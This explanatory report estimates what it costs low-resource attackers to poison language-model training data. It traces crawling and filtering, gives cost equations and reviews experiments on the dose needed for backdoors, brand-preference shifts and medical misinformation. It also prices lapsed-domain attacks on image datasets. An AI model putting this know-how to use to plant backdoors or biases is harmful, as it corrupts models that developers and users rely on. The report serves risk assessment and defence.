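# The economics of training data poisoning for low-resource attackers

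## How training data is collected and poisoned

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next token of a text (a token is about three quarters of an English word). Developers train them on trillions of tokens, and most of that text comes from the public web, where anybody can publish. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may therefore be able to do so by publishing text on web pages, without breaking into the developer's systems, if enough of that text ends up in the training data.

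The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Training sets have since become far larger and far more open to contributions from strangers. A risk assessor therefore has to consider cost as well as technique, including how many documents an attacker needs, what it costs to place them, how many end up in a model's training data, and whether the result is worth the expense.

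### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

When a website owner publishes a page, such as a washing machine review with readers' comments, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches) may copy it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. Large developers also run their own crawlers. *From Googlebot to GPTBot*, a survey by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lists OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent.

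Curation then turns crawled pages into training data by extracting their text, filtering it and removing duplicates. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its pipeline in unusual detail, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts at almost every stage. The institute began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024. Stripping out the layout code left 252.6 billion text documents. Rule-based filters removed blocklisted sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut these to 9.7 billion.

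Software then sorted the remainder into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. The team left out low tiers and repeated high ones up to seven times. The final training mix included 3.15 billion distinct web documents, which supplied 4.5 trillion of its 5.9 trillion tokens (76%). Academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

So about 1.2% of the extracted documents reached the model. Much of the loss consists of repeat copies, so the chance that a single poisoned page gets through has to be measured separately. A page that Common Crawl captured in twenty different months counts as twenty documents at the start and one at the end. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports the same pattern in another pipeline built on Common Crawl, where removing exact copies alone cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed only another 2.3 billion.

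Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this mix. Ettinger and colleagues followed it with a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material, 22.5% of which came from the better-rated part of Common Crawl, so the model could train on a well-rated page twice. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on smaller, chosen data. For Olmo 3, this meant fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. By the time a user asks the finished assistant about washing machines, all that remains of the review is a tiny change to the model's internal numbers.

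The newest web pages in a model's training data are probably six months to a year old when the model is released, judging from two cases. Olmo 3's newest web pages dated from December 2024, and the models came out in late 2025. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (April 2026) describes a model whose web data ran to October 2025. Other developers may be faster or slower.

Outsiders can intervene mostly at the beginning, by publishing their own pages or adding text to other people's, for instance in comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates the second route and follows the added text through crawling, extraction and filtering. Curators distribute some datasets only as lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change between the day the curator lists it and the day a developer downloads it. *Poisoning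 Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness and estimates that $60 spent on lapsed web domains could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. Periodic copies of crowd-edited sites such as Wikipedia have a related weakness, since a copy preserves any bad edit that is live when the copy is made, even if volunteers revert it minutes later.

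Outsiders don't control the middle of the pipeline, where developers and their suppliers choose the crawler, the filters and the data mix. Post-training data gives attackers another way in, because it often comes from many people. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that outside contractors supply some of this data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, but they add that the practicality of this is less well studied. This route poorly suits a low-resource attacker, meaning one with ordinary internet access, little money and no access to the developer's systems. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) argued in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often check their private post-training data by hand, which nobody can do with trillions of tokens of web text.

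### What the attacker wants the model to do

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so standard evaluations can miss the backdoor. The behaviour can be almost anything. Souly and colleagues mostly used a harmless one, a switch to gibberish, and 250 documents were enough to plant it in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried triggers that made a model repeat confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests.

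Belief manipulation needs no trigger and shifts what a model says about a subject, such as which brand is better, for every user who asks. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on pairs of products and pairs of facts. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to a rival sentence. Graf and colleagues have since applied this measure to newly trained models. The bar is rather low, because a model can favour one brand by this measure and still give a customer a balanced answer, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about sales.

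The remaining goal is to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. NIST notes that the damage usually shows up in standard performance metrics, and that the simplest version may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. Both points make it less attractive to an attacker with a small budget and a large target. Definitions vary. Graf and colleagues class a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense as degraded, but it is a backdoor by the definition above because the effect depends on those phrases.

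### Poisoned training data and poisoned look-ups

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and planting text for them to find is a different attack. NIST separates the two by whether the attacker controls the training data or the documents a model takes in during use. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending look-up systems, observes that an attack on look-up requires access only to the collection of documents being searched. The attacker doesn't have to get past training filters or wait for the next model, but the effect lasts only as long as the search keeps returning the page. Poisoned training data can keep affecting a model and every copy of it long after the page has disappeared.

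Poisoning of training data and manipulation of AI search are easy to confuse from the outside. OpenAI says it uses GPTBot to collect pages for training, OAI-SearchBot to collect them for search results, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user's question calls for it. But if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes. A chatbot's repeating a planted claim is therefore not enough to show that its training data was poisoned; a tester would at least have to ask again with search switched off. Search manipulation matters to the economics of poisoning mainly because attackers could spend their money on it instead.

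### Who might try it

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, sorts the people who might steal AI companies' research secrets into five tiers by money, staff and time. The table below applies those tiers to data poisoning and groups them under three types of attacker. The budgets and working time come from RAND, but the grouping and the attackers' aims are assumptions.

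| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Staff and working time | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and activist groups | Up to $1,000 for an amateur, $10,000 for a professional | One person, days to weeks | Protest, mischief, promoting a cause, keeping their own work out of AI products |
| Firms | Up to $1 million | About ten people, several months | Better standing for their own product or worse for a competitor's |
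| States | $10 million to $1 billion | 100 to 1,000 people, a year or more | Spreading a narrative, planting backdoors for later use |

RAND's tiers fit firms least well. The $1 million tier describes crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, and an ordinary company resembles none of them. It might spend more than $1 million, or refuse to spend anything because of the legal and reputational risks. The table includes states for comparison, to show what attackers can do when money is not the constraint.

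RAND's figures count the time an attacker spends working, but not the wait that follows. An activist might finish in a weekend and then go most of a year without knowing whether any of the text made it into the training data. That makes poisoning a poor choice for someone who wants attention this month. A firm defending a brand over many years can tolerate the wait better, and a state can tolerate it easily.

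### The estimate

Let *n* be the dose, the amount of poison that must be in the training data for the effect to appear, counted here in documents. Let *p* be the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempted placement ends up in the final training data. Graf and colleagues then give the number of placements an attacker has to attempt:

attempts needed = *n* / *p*

They break *p* down further, into the chance that the attacker can place text on a given page at all, the chance that crawler and extraction software capture it, and the chance that it passes the filters. The three multiply. With a fixed cost *F* (setting up, learning, equipment) and a price *c* per attempt, the rest follows:

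cost = *F* + (*n* / *p*) × *c*

expected gain = *s* × *V* − cost

Here *s* is the probability that the attack works once the dose is in the data, and *V* is what success is worth to the attacker.

Public discussion often leaves out the division by *p*, the fraction of placed documents that reach the training data. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports that opening a backdoor takes "no more than 250 tampered documents", but that figure counts only documents already in the training data. If one placement in a hundred gets there, the attacker must attempt a hundred times as many placements.

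Making *n*/*p* attempts delivers *n* documents only on average, so the attacker falls short about half the time. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, making about 7% more of them would almost always be enough to deliver a dose of 1,000 documents. But failures are probably correlated, because a single new blocklist entry can remove every placement on a site at once. Buying more of the same placements then helps very little.

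The worked examples use a reference case, a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion web tokens. This size is realistic, since Olmo 3 used 4.5 trillion web tokens and JoyAI-LLM Flash used 20.7 trillion tokens from all sources. At 1,000 tokens per document, the reference case's training data contains 10 billion documents. Documents in Olmo 3's web pool average about 840 tokens, which is close enough to 1,000 for these examples.

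Each input to an estimate like this should have a label. "Measured" means someone counted it or ran the experiment, "inferred" means it was calculated from measurements, and "assumed" means it is a judgement or a placeholder. All the values in the toy example below are assumed, and were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Input | Toy value | Step that supplies the real figure |
|---|---|---|
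| Dose, *n* | 1,000 documents | Documents needed |
| Fixed cost, *F* | $500 | Price of placing them |
| Price per attempt, *c* | $0.01 | Price of placing them |
| Inclusion probability, *p* | 1% | Survival through filtering |
| Probability of success, *s* | 10% | Survival through later training |
| Value of success, *V* | $50,000 | The attacker's gain |

The attacker needs 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 attempts. These cost $1,000, which brings the total to $1,500 with the fixed cost. The expected return is 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, so the expected gain is $3,500.

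If the inclusion probability *p* is 0.1% instead of 1%, the attacker needs a million attempts, the cost rises to $10,500, and the gain of $3,500 becomes a loss of $5,500. The attack breaks even when *p* is about 0.22%. An assessor who is unsure of *p* by a factor of ten, which is not much for a quantity like this, cannot say whether the attack is profitable.

The dose of poisoned data can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues measured it as a share of the training data, and their smallest dose was 0.001%. In the reference case, that is 100 million tokens, or 100,000 documents. With the other toy values restored, the attack takes 10 million attempts and costs $100,500 for the same expected return of $5,000. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, the size of the training set doesn't affect the calculation, and larger models are no safer than small ones.

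A developer can use the same equations to plan defenses. Halving *p* doubles the part of the attacker's cost that depends on attempts. One way to lower *p* is to track data provenance, which means recording where each piece of training data came from, when it was collected and whether it has changed. Graf and colleagues suggest using such information to flag or downweight pages that let anyone post without logging in. *V* increases with reach, the number of models, and through them users, that a successful attack affects. An attack on a shared source such as Common Crawl may be worth several times as much as an attack on one company's data, at no extra cost to the attacker.

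## How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Researchers have reported the amount of poisoned data an attack needs both as a number of documents and as a share of the training data. A larger training set protects a model only if the attacker must poison a fixed share of it. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger set may even help the attacker, because it takes in more of the web. Most early results were reported as shares, but the better evidence now favours a fixed number for simple backdoors. The evidence on belief manipulation points the same way, though less firmly. Attacks that try to make a model worse at everything seem to depend on the share.

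### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this the Chinchilla ratio, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of model and data, with 6 billion to 260 billion tokens in each. For every combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

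The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this effect, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose. A perplexity of 50 means, roughly, that each token was as hard to guess as one drawn from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the damage to the text was noticeable.

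All 24 models with 250 poisoned documents passed this threshold, and by the end of training the rise was above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard ratio and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than 20 times smaller with almost the same outcome.

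Final scores so far above the threshold might not show real differences between models, so it also helps to know when the backdoor appeared during training. Souly and colleagues compared the runs by how many poisoned documents each model had been trained on so far. The backdoor appeared after a similar number in models of different sizes, and with 500 poisoned documents the ranges for all the runs overlapped.

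Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked, but the smallest sufficient number could be anywhere between 100 and 250. This range hardly affects the estimated cost of an attack, because a factor of 2.5 is small compared with the uncertainty in the inclusion probability.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the batch better. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model learns a backdoor after a certain number of these steps have included poisoned text. On this account, clean steps in between do little to undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

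They based the idea on another experiment, with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% by changing both the number of batches that contained poison and the amount in each. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on, but the attack needed more samples when each poisoned batch held more of them. This fits the explanation, since packing the same number of samples more densely leaves fewer training steps that include poison.

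The explanation is still incomplete. In a variant of the experiment, the team fed entirely poisoned batches to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. The backdoor worked well after four batches in every case, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250, but four steps is far fewer than the 250 or so that scattered documents would produce. Neither the number of samples nor the number of steps can therefore determine by itself how much poison an attack needs.

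Poisoned documents placed on the web would be at the thinly spread end of this range. If a training run has a million steps (an assumed figure), nearly all of 250 randomly scattered documents will land in different steps. Souly and colleagues also expect dense batches to be unrealistic in a real attack.

Another, simpler reason is probably that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to do anything else when the trigger appears. Adding more clean text then does little to weaken the backdoor. The experiments don't isolate this effect, but if the explanation is right, a fixed number of poisoned documents should work best for backdoors with rare triggers and less well for attacks on topics that ordinary web pages also discuss.

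Fine-tuning allows a wider test of dilution because it takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They increased the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and found little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The formula they fitted to these runs gives about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in the smallest set and about 34 in the largest. They warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so the similarity between the two figures is more reliable than the figures themselves.

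They obtained a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and the switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker doesn't know the developer's learning rate, so their estimate of how many poisoned examples they need could be off by a factor of several, even if the number doesn't depend on dataset size.

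*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that fine-tuning attacks can work with few poisoned examples. The attacks needed at least 100 when the examples' labels were allowed to be wrong. Souly and colleagues added a comparison across very different amounts of clean data.

### From 260 billion tokens to 10 trillion

The reference case has 38 times as much training data as the largest run in the 72-model experiment. To see how far the result might stretch, suppose that the dose *n* grows as a power of the amount of training data *D*:

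*n* ∝ *D*^*b*

Suppose the smallest sufficient dose grows in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power *b*, so that *b* = 0 means a fixed number of documents and *b* = 1 a fixed share. In the experiment, the dose was between 100 and 250 documents for both the smallest and the largest amounts of data. It therefore grew by a factor of at most 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 43, so *b* is at most 0.24. If the same curve continues to 10 trillion tokens, the dose rises by a factor of at most 2.4, to about 600 documents, compared with about 9,600 for a fixed share.

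One weakness of this calculation is that the models grew along with the data. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution. The runs that changed only the amount of data cover just a fourfold range, and their results are compatible with a *b* as high as 0.66. At that value, poisoning a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take up to 2,800 documents. Both figures are upper limits, and the close match between the training curves suggests that the true values are lower.

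Such a model would be trained on about 770 tokens per parameter, whereas no model in the experiment exceeded 40. Ratios well above 40 are common in practice. The largest of the original OLMo models, which Zhang and colleagues imitated on a smaller scale, had 7 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. An assessor should therefore be more cautious about small models trained for a long time than about very large ones.

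Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German as the behaviours to test partly because they could detect both during pretraining. They couldn't do this with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since a model without safety training may give harmful answers anyway. So the behaviours with the best evidence are among the simplest. The team leaves open whether a more complicated one, such as getting an AI agent to take a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents. They measured the 72 models straight after pretraining, and later training can weaken a backdoor.

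### Rereading the older percentages

Zhang and colleagues trained five models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. Because the training sets were all the same size, a given share of poisoned data always meant the same number of poisoned documents, so their results can't show whether the share or the number matters. They tested the gibberish backdoor with 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the training data poisoned. It clearly worked at 0.001% and above, and raising the share from 0.01% to 0.1% added little.

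These results roughly agree with the later ones when both are measured in tokens. In the 2024 experiment, 0.001% was 1 million tokens and 0.0001% was 100,000, so the smallest sufficient dose was probably between those figures. Souly and colleagues' limits of 100 and 250 documents correspond to 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which are within that range. The comparison is inexact because the documents differed and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training. Still, the agreement means that the well-known figure of 0.001% is not evidence that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data. Applied to the reference case, that figure gives 100 million tokens, which may be a hundred times more than an attacker needs.

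For their other goals, Zhang and colleagues tried only 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. That amount made models repeat confidential instructions and changed which products they preferred, but it failed to produce a lasting backdoor for harmful requests. Because they tested nothing smaller, their work doesn't establish 0.1% as the minimum for any of these goals, although people sometimes read it that way.

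Alber, Mankowski, Segev and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by replacing the same share of training tokens, 0.001%, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

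This result is useful because it is closer to what a propagandist or a dishonest seller would want than a switch to gibberish is. It also shows an effect on a subject that clean web pages discuss at length. But the effect is modest, and the number of documents an attacker would need at the same share depends on the size of the training run. In a run of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, or about 1,000 documents of the length assumed in the reference case. In the reference case, it is 100,000 documents. An assessor can't tell from a result at a single share which of these counts to use.

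Larger models may also learn faster from poisoned data, which would help explain why extra clean data matters so little. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. The harmful examples taught models to answer dangerous requests, to speak negatively about a politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. On average, larger models learned harmful behaviour faster from the same examples.

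The trend probably ran the other way in Google's Gemma 2 family, and Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, suggestive but inconclusive. Earlier results were also mixed. Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters made the planted mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model in another of Wan and colleagues' tests, with 11 billion parameters, was the hardest to poison.

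Bowen and colleagues' results cover models with well over 13 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning. They also kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results, like Zhang and colleagues', don't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The results do give reason to think that a larger model helps the attacker, or at least doesn't hinder the attack much.

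### Shifting a preference

Belief manipulation is a harder test of the claim that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, because the web is full of clean text about the same subject. Graf and colleagues trained five small models to favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter for every model and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. Clean models preferred the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time.

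The table below shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure, with the number of poisoned tokens in brackets. Graf and colleagues measured the shifts before post-training, and the token counts are inferred from each model's size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Shift at 0.001% | Shift at 0.01% | Shift at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
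| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1.04 million) | 19.6 (10.4 million) |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.84 million) | 20.7 (28.4 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

In the 0.001% column, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model, with 26,000 poisoned tokens, to 11.2 points in the largest, with 520,000. It also rises in the 0.01% column. If the share determined the effect, both columns would be roughly flat. At 0.1%, the shift has levelled off at about 20 points for every model, so we can't use that column to tell the two rules apart.

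The rise could also occur because larger models may learn faster, since the models in each column get larger as the amount of poison increases. A fairer comparison holds the number of poisoned tokens roughly constant. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, mixed into eleven times as much clean text, and shifted by 11.1 points. At around 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Both comparisons fit the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens much better than the idea that it needs a fixed share of the training data.

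In one less favourable comparison, 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, but 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The difference might be a sign of dilution, or it might be noise. Each score rests on just 20 test comparisons for each of the three pairs, so a gap of five points is not surprising.

Graf and colleagues' results support the view that belief manipulation takes a fixed number of poisoned documents in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. However, faster learning in the larger models may have happened to cancel out the dilution of the poison, in which case the balance could change at other ratios of data to model size. The effect also grows gradually, with no single dose separating failure from success, so an attacker has to decide how large a shift is worth paying for. In these models, roughly 300,000 to 500,000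 poisoned tokens shifted beliefs by about 11 points, 5 million shifted them by nearly 19, and larger doses added almost nothing.

In the reference case, 0.001% of the training data is 100 million tokens, about 190 times the 520,000 that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2 points. If the attack depends only on the number of poisoned tokens, the attacker pays for 520,000. If a larger amount of clean text about a famous brand weakens the poison's effect, the bill could be up to 190 times as high. A little-known product may be an easier target than Boeing because there is less clean text about it, but Graf and colleagues tested only well-known names.

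Converting tokens to documents adds more uncertainty. The comments in Graf and colleagues' filtering simulation averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the poison in their training runs was of similar length, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments. An attacker who publishes whole pages of 1,000 tokens would reach the same total with 520 pages, but these would be less effective than the comments if the number of training steps that include poison matters. Each run also repeated just 40 question-and-answer pairs many times, and more varied text might work better or worse. A range of 500 to 10,000 documents seems reasonable for an 11-point shift, if the fixed number holds.

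### Making the whole model worse

A backdoor barely affects the rest of the model's performance. When Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned Pythia model eight standard tests, its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's. An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse needs far more poisoned data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this general damage. They trained five sizes of model, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on data containing gibberish or sudden switches to French, and compared each poisoned model with a clean one that was otherwise identical. Their measure was Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It is 0.05, for example, if the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher. They found that it approximately follows a power law:

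Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both change with the model's size and how long it has trained. The number of poisoned documents enters the formula only through ε.

The value of *a* determines how quickly the damage fades as the share falls. Halder and colleagues measured values that were not whole numbers, although a simple argument suggests *a* should be 2. Training moves a model towards the parameters that give the lowest error, and a small share of poison shifts those parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Close to a smooth minimum, error grows with the square of the distance, so the damage should be proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues also prove that only whole-number powers are possible under these smoothness assumptions, so at least one assumption must fail in real training.

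They trace the failure to rare examples. Much of the information in language is in patterns that seldom occur, and a model with limited training time learns the common patterns and cuts off most of the rare ones. If it learns more of the rare patterns, its error on clean text falls, but the poison also gains more influence. Halder and colleagues work this out exactly for a simplified regression model. Let τ be the cutoff, so that a higher τ means learning more of the rare patterns, and let *q* describe how quickly examples thin out as they become more extreme. When data is scarce relative to the number of parameters, the damage is

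Δ = *K* × τ^(−*q*) + *C*′ × ε × τ²

where *K* and *C*′ are constants. The first term is the loss from ignoring rare patterns and the second is the influence of the poison. The sum is smallest when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(*q*+2)), and substituting this back makes the damage proportional to ε^(*q*/(*q*+2)). For *q* = 2 the exponent is 0.5, so a tenfold cut in the poisoned share reduces the damage only about threefold. With plentiful data, each poisoned example has more clean ones to outweigh it and the exponent becomes 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 2 that is 1, and the same cut reduces the damage tenfold.

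Applying this regression model to language models requires further assumptions, and Halder and colleagues warn that the power law may not continue down to very small shares. But whatever the exact exponent, as long as *a* is positive, keeping the damage constant means keeping the poisoned share roughly constant, so the amount of poison has to grow with the training set. This fits the earlier point about opposition from clean text, because all of the clean data counteracts sabotage, while almost none of it counteracts a backdoor.

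Halder and colleagues deliberately used larger shares than the backdoor researchers did, but their power law has no threshold at which sabotage starts to succeed. An illustrative share is 0.1%, the largest that Zhang and colleagues used. In the reference case this is 10 billion tokens, or 10 million documents, which is 40,000 times the 250 that planted a backdoor. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents are about 0.000004% of the reference case. Even with an exponent of 0.5, they would do less than a hundredth of the general damage that 0.1% does.

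### Doses for the estimate

For a simple backdoor, 250 documents is a sensible value of *n*, with 600 and 2,800 as more cautious alternatives. For belief manipulation, an assessor should run the estimate twice, once with a few thousand documents and once with 100,000, because the evidence doesn't yet rule out heavy dilution in a training set this size. The 1,000 documents in the earlier toy example would be plausible for either goal. All doses below are numbers of documents already in the training data, and the effects are those seen before any later training unless the table indicates otherwise.

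| Goal | Dose that worked in experiments | Dose in the reference case | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a simple behaviour | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens (measured) | 250 to 600 documents, or up to 2,800 for a small model trained on far more text than usual (inferred) | High up to 13 billion parameters, moderate above that |
| Backdoor with a complex behaviour | About 4,100 samples for a switch to German, in entirely poisoned batches (inferred) | 250 to several thousand documents (assumed) | Low |
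| Backdoor planted during fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples for a switch to German (measured) | Tens to a few hundred examples, in the fine-tuning data rather than the web data (inferred) | High that the number matters more than the share, moderate for the figure |
| Belief manipulation, a shift of about 11 points | 284,000 to 520,000 tokens (inferred from measured shares) | 500 to 10,000 documents if the number matters, 100,000 if the share does (inferred) | Moderate up to 1.3 billion parameters, low for the reference case |
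| More frequent medical errors | 0.001% of training tokens (measured) | Up to 100,000 documents (inferred) | Low |
| General loss of quality | No threshold; damage grows with the share (measured) | 10 million documents for a share of 0.1% (assumed) | High that it takes far more than a backdoor, low for the figure |

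## What it costs to place poisoned documents

An assessor needs the fixed cost *F* and the price per attempt *c* to work out the total cost of a dose. The best-documented price is for lapsed web domains, though the labour probably costs more than the domains. For most other routes, the assessor has to estimate a price from working time and materials. The estimates here assume $20 an hour for ordinary work and $100 an hour for skilled technical work. An item counts as placed once it is live where a crawler or a dataset's users could collect it. The inclusion probability covers whether it then reaches the training data.

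### Lapsed web domains

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues published the first estimate of what a poisoning attack costs. They studied image datasets whose makers distribute lists of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, for reasons of size, copyright and privacy. Domain registrations expire unless the owner renews them, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive from every listed address on it.

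"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a 2022 search for lapsed domains in ten datasets, using domain prices from July 2023. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. LAION-400M lists about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is 40,000 images, at about $0.0015 each. COYO-700M is nearly twice as large, so the same $60 comes to about $0.0008 an image. These prices per image are inferred from the measured domain prices and dataset shares.

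Carlini and colleagues also worked out what $1,000 would buy. In the table below, the shares are minimums, so the inferred prices per image are maximums. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the ten datasets, which doesn't quite match its dataset-by-dataset figures, used here.)

| Dataset and release year | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
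| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | $0.0013 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | $0.0043 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | $0.0049 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,400 | $0.07 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | $0.38 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 | $5 |

PubFig, a small collection of photographs of well-known people, looks more exposed than LAION-400M when measured by the share of images an attacker can poison, but each image costs about a thousand times as much to poison. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items, as the evidence on simple backdoors in language models suggests, price per image is the better guide, and the cheap targets are the large, recent datasets. The price per image also rises as the attacker buys more, because the cheapest images are bought first. In LAION-400M,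 after the first $60, the next $940 buys images at up to $0.006 each, about four times the starting price.

The bulk price applies only when any image will do. A domain's new owner can change the image at a URL but not its caption in the dataset, so an attacker with a specific aim needs images whose captions suit it. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images that had suitable captions, on domains priced at $1,000 in total, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of cases. A second attack, which made a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit, worked more than 90% of the time. The suitable images cost up to $1 each, over 600 times the bulk price.

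The $60 registers the domains for a year, and the attack affects only people who download the dataset while the attacker holds them. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, logged the requests for a year and counted at least ten downloads of LAION-400M a month. At that rate an attacker pays about $0.50 per poisoned copy, without knowing who downloaded it or whether they trained a model that anybody uses. The researchers also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs of earlier attempts at the attack and found none.

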